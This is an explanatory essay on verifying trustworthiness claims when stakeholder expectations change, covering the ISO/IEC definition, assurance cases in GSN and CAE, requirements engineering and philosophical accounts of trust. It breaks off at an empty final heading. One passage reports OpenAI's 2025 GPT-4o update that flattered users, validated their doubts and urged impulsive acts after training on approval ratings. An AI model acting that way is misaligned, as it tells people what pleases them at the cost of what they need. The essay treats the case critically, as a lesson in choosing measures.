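# Verifying trustworthiness claims when stakeholder expectations change after deployment

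## What is claimed when a system is called trustworthy?

*Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish this information technology vocabulary. A stakeholder is a person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system, such as a passenger, a regulator or a family living next to a plant.

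Engineers in hazardous industries made claims of this kind, mostly about safety, for decades before anyone wrote the definition down. To support these claims, they developed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. ISO and IEC also cite the rise of AI as one reason for the vocabulary.

In all these fields, the people a system affects can come to want something different from it after its approval. A claim that the system meets their expectations may then stop being true even though the system has not changed.

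### The ISO/IEC definition

The definition began as an attempt to get many committees to use the word "trustworthiness" in the same way. In 2019 an advisory group of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, collected contributions on the subject and drew a common wording from them, according to the web page of the working group that later took over the work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *Trustworthiness*, 2026). The vocabulary came out in July 2022, and ISO (2022) lists it as at the close of a review. By October 2026 a draft of the working group's fuller standard on the concepts, ISO/IEC 31303, was out for ballot.

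Four notes accompany the definition. Which characteristics matter, and so need verification, depends on the context, the sector and the particular product. ISO and IEC list fifteen examples, from accountability and accuracy to transparency and usability, but make none of them compulsory. ISO/IEC's *Internet of Things (IoT)* (2024), a related standard for networked devices with an identical definition, gives two illustrations. Traffic lights have to regulate traffic safely, keep out unauthorised controllers and withstand weather and vandalism, whereas an online shop needs secure payment, reliable delivery and a cart that calculates totals correctly. The notes also extend trustworthiness to data, services and organisations, so a hospital can be trustworthy or untrustworthy independently of the machines it runs. Verifiability, under the last note, includes measurability and demonstration by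 objective evidence.

*トラストワージネス*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft of an identical national standard, includes all twelve supporting entries that define those terms. Something is verifiable if a person or a tool can check it for correctness. Objective evidence is data that support the existence or truth of something, from observation, measurement, testing or another source. Measurability is the ability to assess an attribute against a metric, and a metric is a defined method and scale of measurement. The definition of "stakeholder" includes even people who only perceive themselves to be affected by a decision or activity.

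The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no entry for "expectation", so the word keeps its ordinary English meaning, which can be either a prediction of what will happen or a view of what ought to happen. If it meant a prediction, a railway that everyone thought hopeless would meet expectations by running late, so the definition makes sense only if an expectation is something like a demand. But a demand in this loose sense need not be written down, reasonable or consistent with anyone else's, and it has no date attached. ISO and IEC also do not settle who converts it into something measurable. With a metric and objective evidence, an inspector can establish whether a vehicle stops within seven metres, but the vocabulary has no terms for whether seven metres is what the passengers wanted.

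The neighbouring definitions are tighter. Quality is the degree to which a system's characteristics fulfil requirements. Usability concerns specified users with specified goals in a specified context. ISO/IEC took its definition of safety from an older standard on software life cycles, which defined it as an "expectation that a system" would not endanger anyone under defined conditions. ISO/IEC changed this to a "property of a system", but kept expectations in the definition of trustworthiness. A machine therefore remains safe, in the sense of TS 5723, as long as it and its conditions stay the same, but it can cease to be trustworthy if stakeholders' expectations change.

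ISO/IEC's Internet of Things standard partly closes the gap. It describes trustworthiness as validated evidence that the system's requirements "are met at a point of time", which replaces expectations with requirements and ties the claim to a particular time. The same document describes trustworthiness as a "deterministic characteristic" of a system and, in a note, as possibly subjective, because the criteria often depend on who set them. These descriptions can both be true if the choice of criteria is subjective but whether the system meets them, once they are fixed, is a matter of fact.

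### Trust without trustworthiness, and the reverse

Trust is an attitude, which the Internet of Things standard defines as the degree of confidence a user or other stakeholder has that a system will behave as intended. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues likewise treat trust as a psychological state of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of the system. They note that either can occur without the other.

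The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, did not deserve the trust placed in it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts that the technical cause was leaking fuel meeting an exposed hot pipe. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Human Factors 101's online account of the official review, reports that the design flaws had lain dormant for decades while people widely assumed the aircraft was safe.

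Conversely, a system can be trustworthy without being trusted. A hospital might run a driverless shuttle from its car park to its entrance. The shuttle does everything that patients could reasonably ask of it, and its test records would satisfy any engineer who read them. But the patients have not read the records and do not like the look of an empty driver's seat, so they walk.

A survey of how confident people feel is poor evidence of whether a system deserves that confidence. Stakeholders' attitudes still enter the ISO/IEC definition through their expectations, in the sense of what they demand of the system. A patient may demand that the shuttle stop for pedestrians while doubting that it will. Whether the shuttle is trustworthy depends partly on whether it meets that demand, regardless of the patient's doubt.

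Research papers define trustworthiness by stakeholders' expectations less often than one might think. Máté and colleagues reviewed 128 works and identified two core parts of trustworthiness: a system's ability to do dependably what it is intended to do, and the possibility for stakeholders to assess that ability. The second part corresponds closely to meeting expectations "in a verifiable way". The first depends on what designers intend rather than what stakeholders expect, and designers can write down their intentions and keep them fixed. The works also disagree widely on what to measure, listing from five to more than forty characteristics.

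### The assurance case

Anyone who calls a system trustworthy owes an account of how they know. Engineers usually give it in the form of an assurance case: a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a claim about a system is true. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. For the hospital shuttle, with invented numbers, a very small one might run like this:

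- Claim: on the route from car park to entrance, by day and at no more than 15 km/h, the shuttle is acceptably safe for people on foot.
- Argument: the shuttle endangers them only by failing to stop, and the hospital accepts a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 encounters.
- Evidence: in 3,000 test runs towards a dummy on the route, the shuttle stopped short every time.
- Assumption: the dummy and the test conditions resemble the people and conditions that the shuttle will meet.

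The route, the daylight and the speed limit are the context. They define where the claim applies, so the case does not support running the shuttle at night. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an acceptance criterion, a measurable condition that stands in for a patient's expectation that the shuttle won't hit them. The number of test runs follows from this criterion. If the shuttle failed once in every 1,000 encounters on average, it would complete 3,000 without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time, so the tests support the criterion at the conventional 95 per cent confidence level. An assumption is a condition that the people making the case accept as true without proving it.

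A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. If all the tests took place in a dry August, for example, wet leaves are a defeater for the evidence, because they lengthen the stopping distance and nobody has tested on them. The argument may have a defeater too, since the doors could trap somebody's hand even if the brakes never failed. A collision would count against the claim directly.

Safety cases came out of the British nuclear industry, though accounts of the date differ. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* connects the country's first licensing law and its nuclear inspectorate with the 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale. Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, while *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, puts the roots of the practice in the 1950s. Under a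 condition of the site licence, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) explains, a licensee must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, with a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

Accidents did much to spread the idea. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 changed the British approach to major hazards on land, and after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988 the government drew up safety-case regulations for offshore installations. Barrell (1992), then head of the national safety regulator's offshore division, described the progress of those regulations. Defence and rail also adopted the method. The use of an explicit argument, rather than a large collection of analyses, dates mostly from the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy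 Adelard built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. "Assurance case" later became the general term, once people wanted to argue for security and other properties in the same way.

It is hard to establish how much good safety cases do. Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether they make systems safer than other uses of the same money and effort would, and the main study of their effectiveness rests on a literature review and interviews with practitioners. One plausible objection is that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it is not, a form of confirmation bias. The Nimrod had a safety case, which Human Factors 101 calls a paperwork exercise that gave a false sense of security. None of this refutes the method, and Habli and colleagues note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. But the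 existence of an assurance case is weak evidence for its claim, so somebody has to read the argument.

### Verification, validation and a moving target

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated criteria. One definition in *Verification (glossary)*, from SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers, defines it in terms of satisfying the criteria for starting the next stage of a project. Validation is checking that the stated criteria capture what stakeholders need and expect.

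The shuttle can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the engineers' specification requires it to stop for a standing adult, and it meets this criterion in 3,000 runs with a standing adult dummy. But many people on the hospital route use wheelchairs, and the sensors scan above the height of a seated patient. Another 3,000 runs with the same dummy would only confirm that the shuttle meets the specification. The mistake is in the specification, and the engineers would find it by asking patients or watching them.

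The ISO/IEC definition uses the single word "verifiable" where engineers distinguish verification from validation. The word covers both only if somebody has validated the criteria first and they stay valid. In the shuttle's second year, long after the wheelchair problem was fixed, a similar vehicle injures a pedestrian in another city. The patients' association tells the hospital that 1 failure in 1,000 is no longer acceptable and that it now expects fewer than 1 in 10,000. Nobody has changed the software, the route or the brakes. The 3,000 clean runs still support the original figure, but supporting the new one by the same method would take about 30,000.

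The shuttle may already meet the new expectation. Its true failure rate might be 1 in 50,000, in which case more testing could show that it does. If the true rate is instead 1 in 5,000, the claim that the shuttle is trustworthy was true last year but is false now. If the association had asked for the shuttle to stop filming passers-by, the braking tests would have been irrelevant.

Verification needs a fixed criterion, so somebody has to settle on a list of expectations as of some date, as aircraft certifiers and nuclear regulators do in their different ways. The ISO/IEC definition refers to the expectations themselves, with no date, and people keep revising those for as long as the system is in use. One response is that claims of this form can never be verified. Another is to read a date into each claim, in the manner of the Internet of Things standard. The claim can then be checked, but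 knowing that the shuttle met the expectations other patients held in March is of limited use to a patient about to step in front of it in November.

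## How does an assurance case turn an expectation into something that can be checked?

To write even a small assurance case for its shuttle, the hospital had to translate "it won't hit me" into a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 encounters. Testing could not have determined which rate to choose. A full-size case contains many steps like this. Engineers usually draw them as a tree, with a broad claim at the top and test reports at the bottom, so that readers can find and challenge each step.

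### Goal Structuring Notation

One common way of drawing the tree is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York. SCSC, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, is a British professional network that maintains the GSN standard and published its third version in May 2021. The notation has six main elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures".
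- A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals.
- A solution is a reference to a piece of evidence.
- A context element pins down what the words in a goal or strategy refer to.
- An assumption means the same as in the shuttle's case.
- A justification gives the author's reason for thinking a goal or strategy acceptable.

Solid-headed arrows connect a goal to whatever supports it, while hollow-headed arrows connect goals and strategies to their context, assumptions and justifications.

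SCSC's running example is an assurance case for a factory press. The top goal is that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant, and three context elements point to documents on the press, its operation and the plant. Two lines of argument support the goal, one that every identified operating hazard has been dealt with and the other that the press complies with every applicable regulation. One of the three hazards is that the drive machinery could trap an operator's hands. The case addresses this hazard with the claims that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and that the press will halt if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the claim about the cage. The claim about tampering needs further argument before evidence can support it.

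An assurance case breaks a claim like "acceptably safe", which no one can check directly, into narrower goals, until it reaches something an inspector can check, such as a cage. But the author chooses which goals to include. All three hazards in the example involve trapped limbs or bodies, so the case has no goal about noise, even if a worker also expects their hearing to be protected.

SCSC deliberately leaves "safe" undefined in the top goal. Its meaning is "defined by whatever argument is put forward" to support that goal, so the author doesn't have to write a definition that the rest of the tree would only repeat. But an argument that defines its own conclusion can hardly fail to support it, so the worker has to notice when a branch is missing. SCSC does warn that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and recommends that reviewers argue against it.

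### Concretion and its side-claim

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the other common notation, makes the choice of definition easier to see. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists the notation's elements as claims, arguments and evidence, the same three as in the shuttle's case. CAE adapts Toulmin's account of everyday reasoning. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra explain in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that Toulmin distinguished the facts behind a claim, the general rule that lets people infer the claim from those facts, and the backing for that rule. CAE combines the rule and its backing in the argument.

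Early users could write any argument they liked. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, looked at the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps from them. There are five, which Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, define in a line each:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for each hazard.
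- Substitution swaps a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent object, such as the tested shuttle for the one in service.
- Calculation or proof works out some value in the claim.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a result to the claim that it directly supports.
- Concretion gives some aspect of a claim a more precise definition.

Concretion is normally the first block below the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a claim like "the system is adequately secure" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute, so the case's author must replace it before applying the other blocks. For the shuttle, concretion replaced "acceptably safe for people on foot" with "fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters".

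Each block usually comes with a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step is valid. When an author decomposes a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, summarise a stricter version of CAE in which the side-claim and the lower claims should together entail the upper one. If V is the vague claim, P the precise one and C the side-claim, then

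$$C \wedge P \Rightarrow V$$

For a concretion, C must state that any system meeting the precise claim also meets the vague one. The reverse need not hold, because a hospital that demands more of its shuttle than patients do will waste money but won't mislead them. If the lower claims only suggest the upper one without entailing it, Bloomfield and Rushby want whoever writes the case to flag the step and take special care over it.

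Testing the shuttle cannot support this side-claim, because the side-claim is about what patients mean by "safe". The hospital would need evidence from interviews, complaints, a regulator's guidance or some precedent that patients have accepted. Engineers would call this validation, and the side-claim makes it part of the argument.

The side-claim also limits what testing can achieve. Suppose the hospital is 99 per cent sure that the shuttle meets the criterion but only 80 per cent sure that the criterion captures what patients expect. Its confidence that both are true lies between 79 and 80 per cent. More test runs could raise the first figure to 99.9 per cent, but the combined figure still could not exceed 80. Spending a month talking to patients might increase it more, by raising the hospital's confidence in the criterion.

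The tree has a smaller gap at the bottom, where Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim (what the evidence is) from a useful claim (what the evidence means). For example, "The shuttle stopped in all 3,000 runs" is a measured claim. The useful claim "The shuttle will fail fewer than once in 1,000 encounters with patients" follows from it only if the test runs resemble the encounters.

### What testing can and cannot reach

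Requirements engineers, who work out what software has to achieve before programmers build it, faced a similar problem. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson found, as Zave recalls, that they could not write meaningful specifications until they had settled what a requirement was. Their answer came in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which separates the machine, meaning the computer system to be built, from the environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as the part of the real world relevant to the project.

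A requirement, according to Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, is a condition on the environment alone. A specification tells programmers enough to build the machine without learning anything more about the environment. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation between the two as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

$$W, S \vdash R$$

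W stands for the domain assumptions, which are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol between them means "entail", so if W is true and the machine satisfies S, R must be satisfied.

For the shuttle, R is that it never hits a pedestrian. S is that it brakes whenever its sensors detect an object at the height of a standing adult's chest. W includes the assumption that everyone on the route is tall enough to be detected. The patients in wheelchairs made W false, and R failed even though the shuttle met S.

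Testing provides evidence about S, but checking W requires finding out who uses the car park. The patients expect R. Most of them will never hear of S and would not care about it if they did.

The formula takes R as given, but few stakeholders start with a requirement precise enough to use in it. "I want to feel safe crossing to the entrance" is an expectation that several different requirements could express. Concretion covers the earlier step from expectation to R. A complete translation therefore needs a side-claim to get from expectation to requirement, domain assumptions to get from requirement to specification, and then tests. If patients' expectations later change, the side-claim becomes false, but the tests of S and the observations behind W may all remain correct.

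### A worked example: the appointment assistant

Suppose the same hospital wants to claim that "patients can rely on this appointment assistant". The assistant is software that books outpatient appointments over the phone. Before choosing criteria, the hospital interviews patients and reads a year of complaints. It finds three recurring worries and turns each into an acceptance criterion. The numbers here are invented.

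| What patients expect | Acceptance criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| If it says Tuesday at ten, someone is expecting me on Tuesday at ten | Matching: of the bookings it confirms, fewer than 1 in 1,000 differ in clinic, date or time from the entry in the hospital's booking system | Test bookings, compared with the entries |
| If I am in danger, it gets me a person | Transfer: it puts at least 99 per cent of callers who report a symptom on the hospital's urgent list through to a nurse within 60 seconds | Scripted calls, timed |
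| It works for people like me | Access: the share of patients who complete a booking unaided differs by no more than 5 percentage points between any two of four listed groups | A trial with patients from each group |

In CAE terms, a concretion replaces "can rely on" with "meets the matching, transfer and access criteria". A decomposition then gives each criterion its own branch. At the bottom of the matching branch, evidence incorporation links the test results to a claim about what was measured, such as "3,000 test bookings produced no mismatch". A calculation turns this count into a bound on the failure rate, as for the shuttle, and a substitution extends the bound from test callers to patients.

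The counts, times and percentages are measurements. Judgement carries the argument in these places:

- **The meaning of "rely".** The interviews show what patients said, but the hospital decided that three worries were enough. Some patients also asked who listens to the recordings, and the hospital left privacy out.
- **The thresholds.** A test can measure the mismatch rate but can't show that 1 in 1,000 is low enough. The hospital might measure how often its human clerks make the same mistake and demand that the assistant do better. It would then be judging that patients expect a machine to beat a clerk and nothing more.
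- **The urgent list.** Doctors chose the symptoms. A caller who says only that he feels a bit strange may be having a stroke, and he won't count towards the transfer criterion at all.
- **The four groups.** Patients over 75 are one of them and patients with a stammer are not.
- **The domain assumptions.** What the patient expects is a person waiting in the clinic, whereas the test compares two records. The two coincide only if staff work from the booking system and nobody moves a clinic without telling the patient.
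- **The test callers.** The hospital assumes that they speak and hesitate much as its patients do.

Measurements could replace some of these judgements. An auditor could sit in the clinic for a week and count how often a patient with a correct entry finds nobody expecting them, which would test the domain assumption directly. Comparing the scripts with recordings of real calls would help in judging the test callers. No similar exercise would settle the meaning of "rely" or the thresholds. More interviews would narrow the range of defensible answers, but someone at the hospital would still have to choose one.

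Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, such as formal proofs, to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones. By that ranking, this case is uneven, because the matching branch has a respectable probabilistic argument while the concretion above it, on which all three branches depend, has at best a qualitative one.

Reviewers can use software to find the judgements in a case if the author has labelled them. In a document that maps GSN onto a more general data format, SCSC classes every GSN assumption as "assumed" and every justification as "axiomatic". Software could therefore list each statement in the hospital's case that rests on the author's word, but it would miss any assumption the author never wrote down, such as the one about staff working from the booking system.

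### Ethical expectations

The access criterion is about fairness, and both GSN and CAE allow top claims about properties other than safety. Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a method and free software tool for making cases about properties such as fairness and explainability. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case*, TEA simplifies GSN so that more kinds of stakeholders can take part.

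*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies an assurance case to software that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The top claim is that the system is fair. The paper objects that most work on fair AI would immediately replace this claim with a statistic. Its example of how that can go wrong is COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had a precise criterion and supporting data, but they disagreed about which criterion expressed fairness, and more data on COMPAS would not have settled that.

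Kaas and colleagues therefore spread the claim over the system's whole life, from planning to withdrawal, and over clinicians as well as patients. The evidence at the bottom of the case varies with the claim. Documents and meeting logs would support a claim that a suitably diverse team designed the system, while calculated metrics would support a claim that it satisfies a chosen statistical measure of fairness. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. A meeting log can show who attended, but a reader might reasonably doubt that it does much to support the top claim, because a diverse team doesn't guarantee a fairer system.

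The exercise is more convincing as a way of finding gaps. The developers had trained the system on 42,000 patient records and filled in missing values with averages from other patients. If one group of patients had fewer blood tests, these averages would make them look more like other patients than they are. The developers had picked their models because other diabetes researchers commonly used them, and their two performance measures because they were the defaults in a software package. Both measures describe how well predictions match outcomes overall, so the system could score well while serving a small group badly. Kaas and colleagues hold that each of these choices needs a justification in the assurance case, though they do not call any of them unfair.

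*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) applies TEA to a simulation of the UK airspace where aircraft cruise. NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, is building the simulation with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to train and test AI controllers. The assurance case does not cover ethics, safety, security or explainability. Its top claim is that the simulation "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", and the paper defines each of the main terms in a context element before presenting the argument.

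The lowest-level claims here rest on three kinds of evidence. The simulation uses a language model, GPT-5, to generate traffic scenarios on request, and benchmarks test whether each scenario contains the number of aircraft, routes and crossings the user specified. Statistical distances measure how much simulated airspeeds for descending Boeing 737-800s differ from recorded ones. For requests too complex to check automatically, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path, human controllers would rate the result.

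Almost every choice of metric or threshold comes with a written justification. For example, the case requires a score of 100 per cent on the scenario benchmarks, on the grounds that a usable generator has to interpret requests accurately and that a perfect score is possible. GPT-5 reaches that score after an automatic feedback loop points out its mistakes. The paper does not yet claim that the simulation is good enough for its intended use. For now, the case lists the evidence that claim would need and the standard the evidence would have to meet.

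### Does the criterion express the expectation or replace it?

An assistant that put every caller straight through to a nurse would meet all three of the hospital's criteria without booking a single appointment. It would confirm no bookings, so none could be wrong. Given enough nurses, it would transfer every urgent caller in time. Nobody in any of the four groups would complete a booking unaided, so the groups would not differ.

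This is an extreme case of a general objection to the method. Once a precise criterion exists, developers work towards it and reviewers check against it, and both stop considering the expectation it was meant to express. In a fairness example from Kaas and colleagues, a firm whose hiring software discriminates against women adds a rule that selects one woman for every man. The rule makes the selection rates equal without changing the biased model.

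Criteria also tend to drift towards what the evidence can support. When the evidence does not cover a low-level goal and the author can find no more, SCSC advises weakening the goal and then revisiting every goal above it. This is honest, but it means that the available evidence partly determines what the case claims. Keane and colleagues acknowledge a similar compromise. The language model uses a grid with points 20 nautical miles apart to decide whether two aircraft in a scenario interact, a spacing that balances the experience of controllers against what lets the benchmarks "be reasonably achieved".

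Defenders of assurance cases can reply that the side-claim exposes the replacement to challenge. In the appointment case, the side-claim is that patients can rely on any assistant that meets the matching, transfer and access criteria. The assistant that transfers everybody is a counterexample, and therefore a defeater for that claim. The hospital can respond by changing the access criterion to require that at least 85 per cent of patients in each group complete a booking unaided, which that assistant fails. Someone who had only the three test reports would have found nothing to dispute, since every figure in them was correct.

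The reply is sound but incomplete. Vague expectations do not protect anybody either, because a hospital can always claim to have met them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) also calls for a case to include its acceptability criteria "together with their justification", and lists members of the public among the people who may need to see the case. An author who follows this advice has to defend the choice of criterion in writing.

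But a side-claim only makes a challenge possible; it doesn't ensure that anyone raises one. The people who wrote the criteria usually write the side-claim too, and they are the least likely to think of the assistant that transfers everybody. Bishop and colleagues regard convincing people of safety as partly a social process, in which the case must be valid and also persuade a range of stakeholders. Kaas and colleagues want a lay explanation of any link between evidence and claim that requires specialist knowledge. The patients know what they meant by "rely", but the hospital will not hear their objections unless it shows them the side-claim.

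## Whose expectations count, and as of what date?

Suppose the hospital does show patients the side-claim and takes comments for a month. Some patients ask for fewer wrong bookings, and a few want the appointment assistant to move them up the waiting list. Many are content with the assistant because they have never known a hospital phone line to work. The hospital can't turn all of these comments into criteria, so it needs a rule for which expectations count. Next year's comments will differ from this year's, so it also needs to state the date of the expectations it uses.

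### Predictions, demands and entitlements

An expectation can be predictive, about what will happen, or normative, about what somebody owes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. You bring too much lunch to work every day because you misjudge quantities, and a colleague comes to count on the leftovers. The colleague predicts that there will be food, but you don't owe them any, so they have no right to complain on the day you finish your own lunch.

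Trustworthiness in the ISO/IEC sense depends on normative expectations, but these can be mistaken too. People sometimes demand things they aren't owed, or give up on things they are owed. So we should also consider what people are entitled to expect, whether or not they actually expect it.

*Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2022) describes a terrorist who trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd. The car agrees, then takes him to the police station. It has not done what he predicted or, if he thinks a car owes its passenger obedience, what he demanded. He is a stakeholder because he uses the car, so anyone who counts stakeholders' actual expectations has to rate the car as less trustworthy for refusing. Counting only what stakeholders are entitled to avoids this result, because nobody is entitled to have a car kill people for them.

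Public expectations can also be too low. If every booking line in a region loses one appointment in ten, patients will predict that, and after some years they may stop demanding anything better. An assistant that loses one in twenty would then exceed both what they predict and what they demand. By that measure, a hospital could most easily earn a good score among the patients whom earlier services had treated worst.

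Asking what people are entitled to expect helps less when groups disagree. Patients who are late for an appointment want the hospital's shuttle to go faster, and people who cross its route on crutches want it to go slower. Both have a reasonable case. Entitlement rules out a shuttle that races or never arrives, but it doesn't determine the right speed between those extremes. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023), a review of research on trust in AI, compares what a person counts on to a contract whose terms depend on that person's beliefs and priorities. Explainability might matter a great deal to one user and not at all to another.

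Measuring what users like does not settle whose expectations count, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It came to believe that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

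Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it went with the users' approval.

The ratings recorded whether an answer pleased someone who had just read it. A person who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job can reasonably expect more than a pleasing answer. In assurance-case terms, OpenAI had good evidence for a claim about approval but no sound side-claim connecting approval to what users needed. Actual expectations can still be useful evidence, since feedback from users after the release helped change OpenAI's mind. Those users may have applied a standard that the ratings didn't capture.

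### Meeting an expectation or correcting it

Smart and colleagues wrote about national identification systems, which have to serve a whole population with conflicting interests. Most philosophers hold that trustworthiness is relative to a particular person and a particular matter. A dentist may be trustworthy about teeth but not with secrets, and a military drone that serves one army seems trustworthy to that army but not to its enemy. If that is right, anyone who calls an identification system trustworthy has to say to whom.

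Smart and colleagues answer with an analogy to promises. A good promiser keeps their promises and avoids making ones they can't keep. Someone who promises to repay a loan without having the means, then wins the lottery and repays it, has kept the promise but isn't a good promiser. The drone has made no promise to enemy soldiers, and they know not to count on it, so they have no trust in it that it could betray.

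From this they derive what they call the expectation-oriented account, in which being trustworthy means being disposed to minimise errors in the expectations people form when they trust you. You can do this by acting as they expect, or by telling them beforehand that you won't. Other expectations don't matter. If someone assumes from prejudice that you are bad at maths, being good at it doesn't make you untrustworthy. On this account, trustworthiness is absolute if everybody's errors carry the same weight, and relative if some people's errors carry more.

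Suppose the appointment assistant gets 1 booking in 200 wrong, while patients believe it gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. The hospital could close this gap by repairing the software or by publishing the true error rate.

When the patients' association began to demand fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, a shuttle that fell short was no longer trustworthy under the ISO/IEC definition. Under the expectation-oriented account, the hospital could remain trustworthy by telling patients, in time for them to act on it, that the shuttle does not meet the new figure or that nobody knows whether it does. An assessor would then have to examine the shuttle's brakes and also check whether the hospital noticed the new demand and answered it honestly.

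Smart and colleagues concede that many identification systems cannot detect when somebody is relying on them by mistake, although they think AI might help. In the meantime, they want operators to publish commitments and build systems that meet them. These commitments must not conflict. For example, an operator that pledges both to protect citizens' data and to obey every official will have to break one of those pledges the first time an official asks for a protected file.

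Hawley (2020) argues in *How To Be Trustworthy* that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments and broken promises. It does not require living up to other people's unreasonable expectations. Unwanted trust can be a burden, because people who decline to do what others have come to expect of them often get an undeserved reputation for being unreliable. On this account, the terrorist's expectation does not count for the car, and the association's new figure does not count for the hospital until the hospital commits to it.

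The accounts differ on misunderstandings. A patient might believe that the assistant will ring her back if her clinic moves, although the hospital has never said so. On Hawley's view, the patient has made a mistake, and the hospital has broken no commitment unless its behaviour implied one. On the expectation-oriented view, a hospital that knows patients believe this and doesn't correct them is less trustworthy for it. Smart and colleagues think the accounts are compatible, since commitments are one source of expectations, but what the hospital should do here depends on which account it follows.

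Hawley's account is easier to use when verifying a claim, because an auditor can list and date an organisation's explicit commitments, whereas finding out what patients believe takes a survey that must be repeated as their beliefs change. But Hawley is chiefly concerned with individuals under pressure from others, and she notes that mistaken expectations are especially hard to correct when the mistaken person has more social power. A hospital has more power than its patients, and it also writes the leaflets they read. An overloaded friend can fairly say "I never promised that", but there is more reason to be sceptical when an institution uses the same defence.

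### Could a provider succeed by lowering expectations?

The hospital could warn patients in a recorded message before every call that the assistant often makes mistakes and that they should not rely on it. If patients believed the warning, their expectations would become almost entirely accurate without the assistant improving. Hawley's account has a similar weakness, because a party can avoid breaking commitments by making none.

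Smart and colleagues' own examples suggest a partial answer. When someone says openly that they won't do something, others can turn elsewhere and avoid being harmed by depending on them. A shop that labels its cord as unfit for climbing, for example, lets climbers know to buy a different one. But this works only if people have an alternative. A patient with no other way to book still depends on the assistant after hearing the message, and will only be less surprised when it fails. National identification systems pose the same problem, because a citizen who distrusts one usually can't choose another.

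The best reply uses Hawley's idea of meta-commitments, which are commitments to take on further commitments. People acquire them through friendship, work and other dealings, and someone who has them can be untrustworthy for repeatedly refusing new obligations. By accepting outpatients, a hospital has plausibly committed itself to offering them some dependable way to make an appointment, and the recorded message would not cancel that commitment. But this reply rests on the hospital's role rather than on what patients expect, so somebody still has to decide what the role requires.

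Correcting mistaken expectations honestly is still worthwhile. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles*, want manufacturers to tell the public about remaining risk before deployment, since engineering can't remove all of it. They think accidents at Uber and Cruise had such severe consequences partly because the public was unprepared; both companies suspended their automated vehicle operations. They also doubt that a formal safety argument suits everyone, and propose deriving simpler documents from it for particular audiences. An honest accident figure would correct a belief that such vehicles never crash, but it wouldn't show that pedestrians, who didn't choose to share the road with them, ought to accept the risk.

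### The law's answer: entitlement at a date

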